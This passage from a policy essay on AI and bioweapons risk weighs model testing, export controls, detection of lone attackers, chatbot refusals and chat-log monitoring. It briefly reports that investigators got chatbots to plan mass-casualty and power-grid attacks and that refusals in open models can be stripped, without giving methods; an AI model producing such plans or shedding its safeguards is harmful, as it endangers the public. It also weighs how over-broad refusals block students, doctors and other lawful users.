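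Tests of the models may not settle the matter. James Zhang reports that Anthropic warned in February 2026 that it might soon be difficult or impossible to show clearly that a model had not crossed the company's next danger threshold. Zhang and colleagues, in whose study novices did so well on written biology problems, want developers and governments either to show that a model doesn't make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or to add much stronger safeguards before wide release. Ouagrham-Gormley objects to starting from the worst case. She wants regulators to first watch what scientists actually manage to do with AI, and warns that hasty rules could hold back medicine and industry while achieving little. Her approach is sensible if harm builds up slowly enough to correct, but risky if the first clear evidence could be an epidemic.

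### Which policies each side prefers

Someone who thinks that AI answers add little will prefer to control materials and detect plotters. Ouagrham-Gormley argues for export controls on the grounds that they force a secret programme to collect equipment from scattered sources, and the pieces may not work well together. The programme then has to do more experiments, which expose what its staff don't know. Controls on materials can therefore make a lack of skill a greater obstacle.

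She also wants the Biological Weapons Convention to include inspections. She argues that in Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum Shinrikyo, the prospect of a search alone could make a programme stop work, move its equipment or destroy some of its stock. Aum's case is less encouraging than she suggests, because fear of a police raid also provoked the Tokyo attack. Export controls and treaty inspections would also do little about someone who buys what he needs in a local shop, which is why the European Union makes sellers report suspicious purchases.

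Detection has a good record against lone attackers. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, a study of 55 of them, found that most were poor at keeping secrets and generally revealed their motives or capabilities months or even years before attacking. Someone still has to connect the signs, which Norway's security service failed to do with Breivik. An opinion article in TIME proposes joint teams to combine governments' secret intelligence with technology companies' data. In the United States, responsibility for biological threats is divided among departments, and War on the Rocks, a defence journal, criticises the lack of a single body to coordinate their work.

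Those who expect AI to replace much of a teacher's help focus more on the models. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, Brent and McKelvey call for better tests and for limits on who can use the most powerful models. They also want to limit who can obtain other sensitive capabilities, so they don't reject the sceptics' measures. When they posted an earlier version in June 2025, they conceded that it might already be too late to make meaningful use of better tests.

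| Policy | Limit it tightens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals by AI companies | Explicit knowledge, and skill if advice can teach | Workarounds and open models; lawful users lose help |
| Monitoring of chats | Time | Open models leave the company no record; loss of privacy |
| Control of materials | Materials, and indirectly skill | Many materials have lawful uses; builders may switch weapons |
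| Reports by suppliers and the public | Time | Police may ignore the report or find nothing |

Refusals are the least reliable of these at present. GAO's *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025) warned that no current system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards. GAO's covert test of four chatbots a year later supported this warning. Meyer (2026) also describes the test in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its refusals, and the developer can't see what they ask it. Refusals therefore improve safety most while the models that companies keep on their own computers are much more capable than the open ones.

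Companies also disagree about whom they are trying to stop. In April 2026, James Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve developers. Amazon's policy describes someone without expert knowledge, Anthropic's includes people with basic technical backgrounds, and several don't specify anyone. These choices matter because AI helps different users in different ways. Chan and colleagues expect lone actors to gain mainly information and help with problems, while organised groups can combine the answers with skills and equipment they already have. Insiders may be able to avoid the checks entirely.

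### Lawful users and chat logs

Every refusal rule also stops people with good reasons to ask, such as students, farmers, safety officers and doctors who treat poisoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten million people ask about a subject and ten of them are plotters. A filter that blocks nine plotters and only 1 percent of everyone else still blocks about 100,000 lawful users. Some of the nine plotters will then find the answer elsewhere.

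Refusing to answer questions about everyday chemistry would do more harm than good, but refusing a narrow question about a dangerous virus could be worthwhile, because few people need to ask it and the answer could do enormous harm if misused. A company can reduce the loss to legitimate users by giving verified specialists fuller access, although this helps students and amateur scientists least if they have no institution to vouch for them.

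Monitoring can help the police without denying answers to lawful users. Park Ji-eun (박지은, 2026) reports in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* that a Florida man repeatedly told ChatGPT in March 2026 that he planned to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reviewed the messages and alerted the FBI, which passed the case to local police. They arrested him, and he later pleaded guilty. Küstür (2026) describes in *ChatGPT mesajları sonrası OpenAI FBI’ı devreye soktu* a similar case in Brazil, where police arrested a man who had written about killing his eight-year-old son.

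Neither man is known to have been building a weapon, and both had stated their intentions openly. A careful builder would probably ask only technical questions, which look much like a student's. His chat log may still help investigators afterwards, as in Palm Springs, where they used the bomber's log to date his research. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes The Washington Post's description of such chats as a "fast-growing trove of intimate data" that police can seek. IBTimes UK's *Private ChatGPT Conversations Are Increasingly Turning Up as Evidence* (2026) warns users that these conversations lack the legal privilege that covers what people tell their lawyers.

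That publicity may deter some plotters, but it may also drive the more careful ones to open models that keep no record outside their own computers. OpenAI's rule allows it to alert the police when its reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. A man in the second month of a nine-month project is unlikely to count as an imminent threat, so a company that waited for one would report him late. Reporting people earlier could send the police far more names than the 41 that Norway's security service failed to deal with in 2010.
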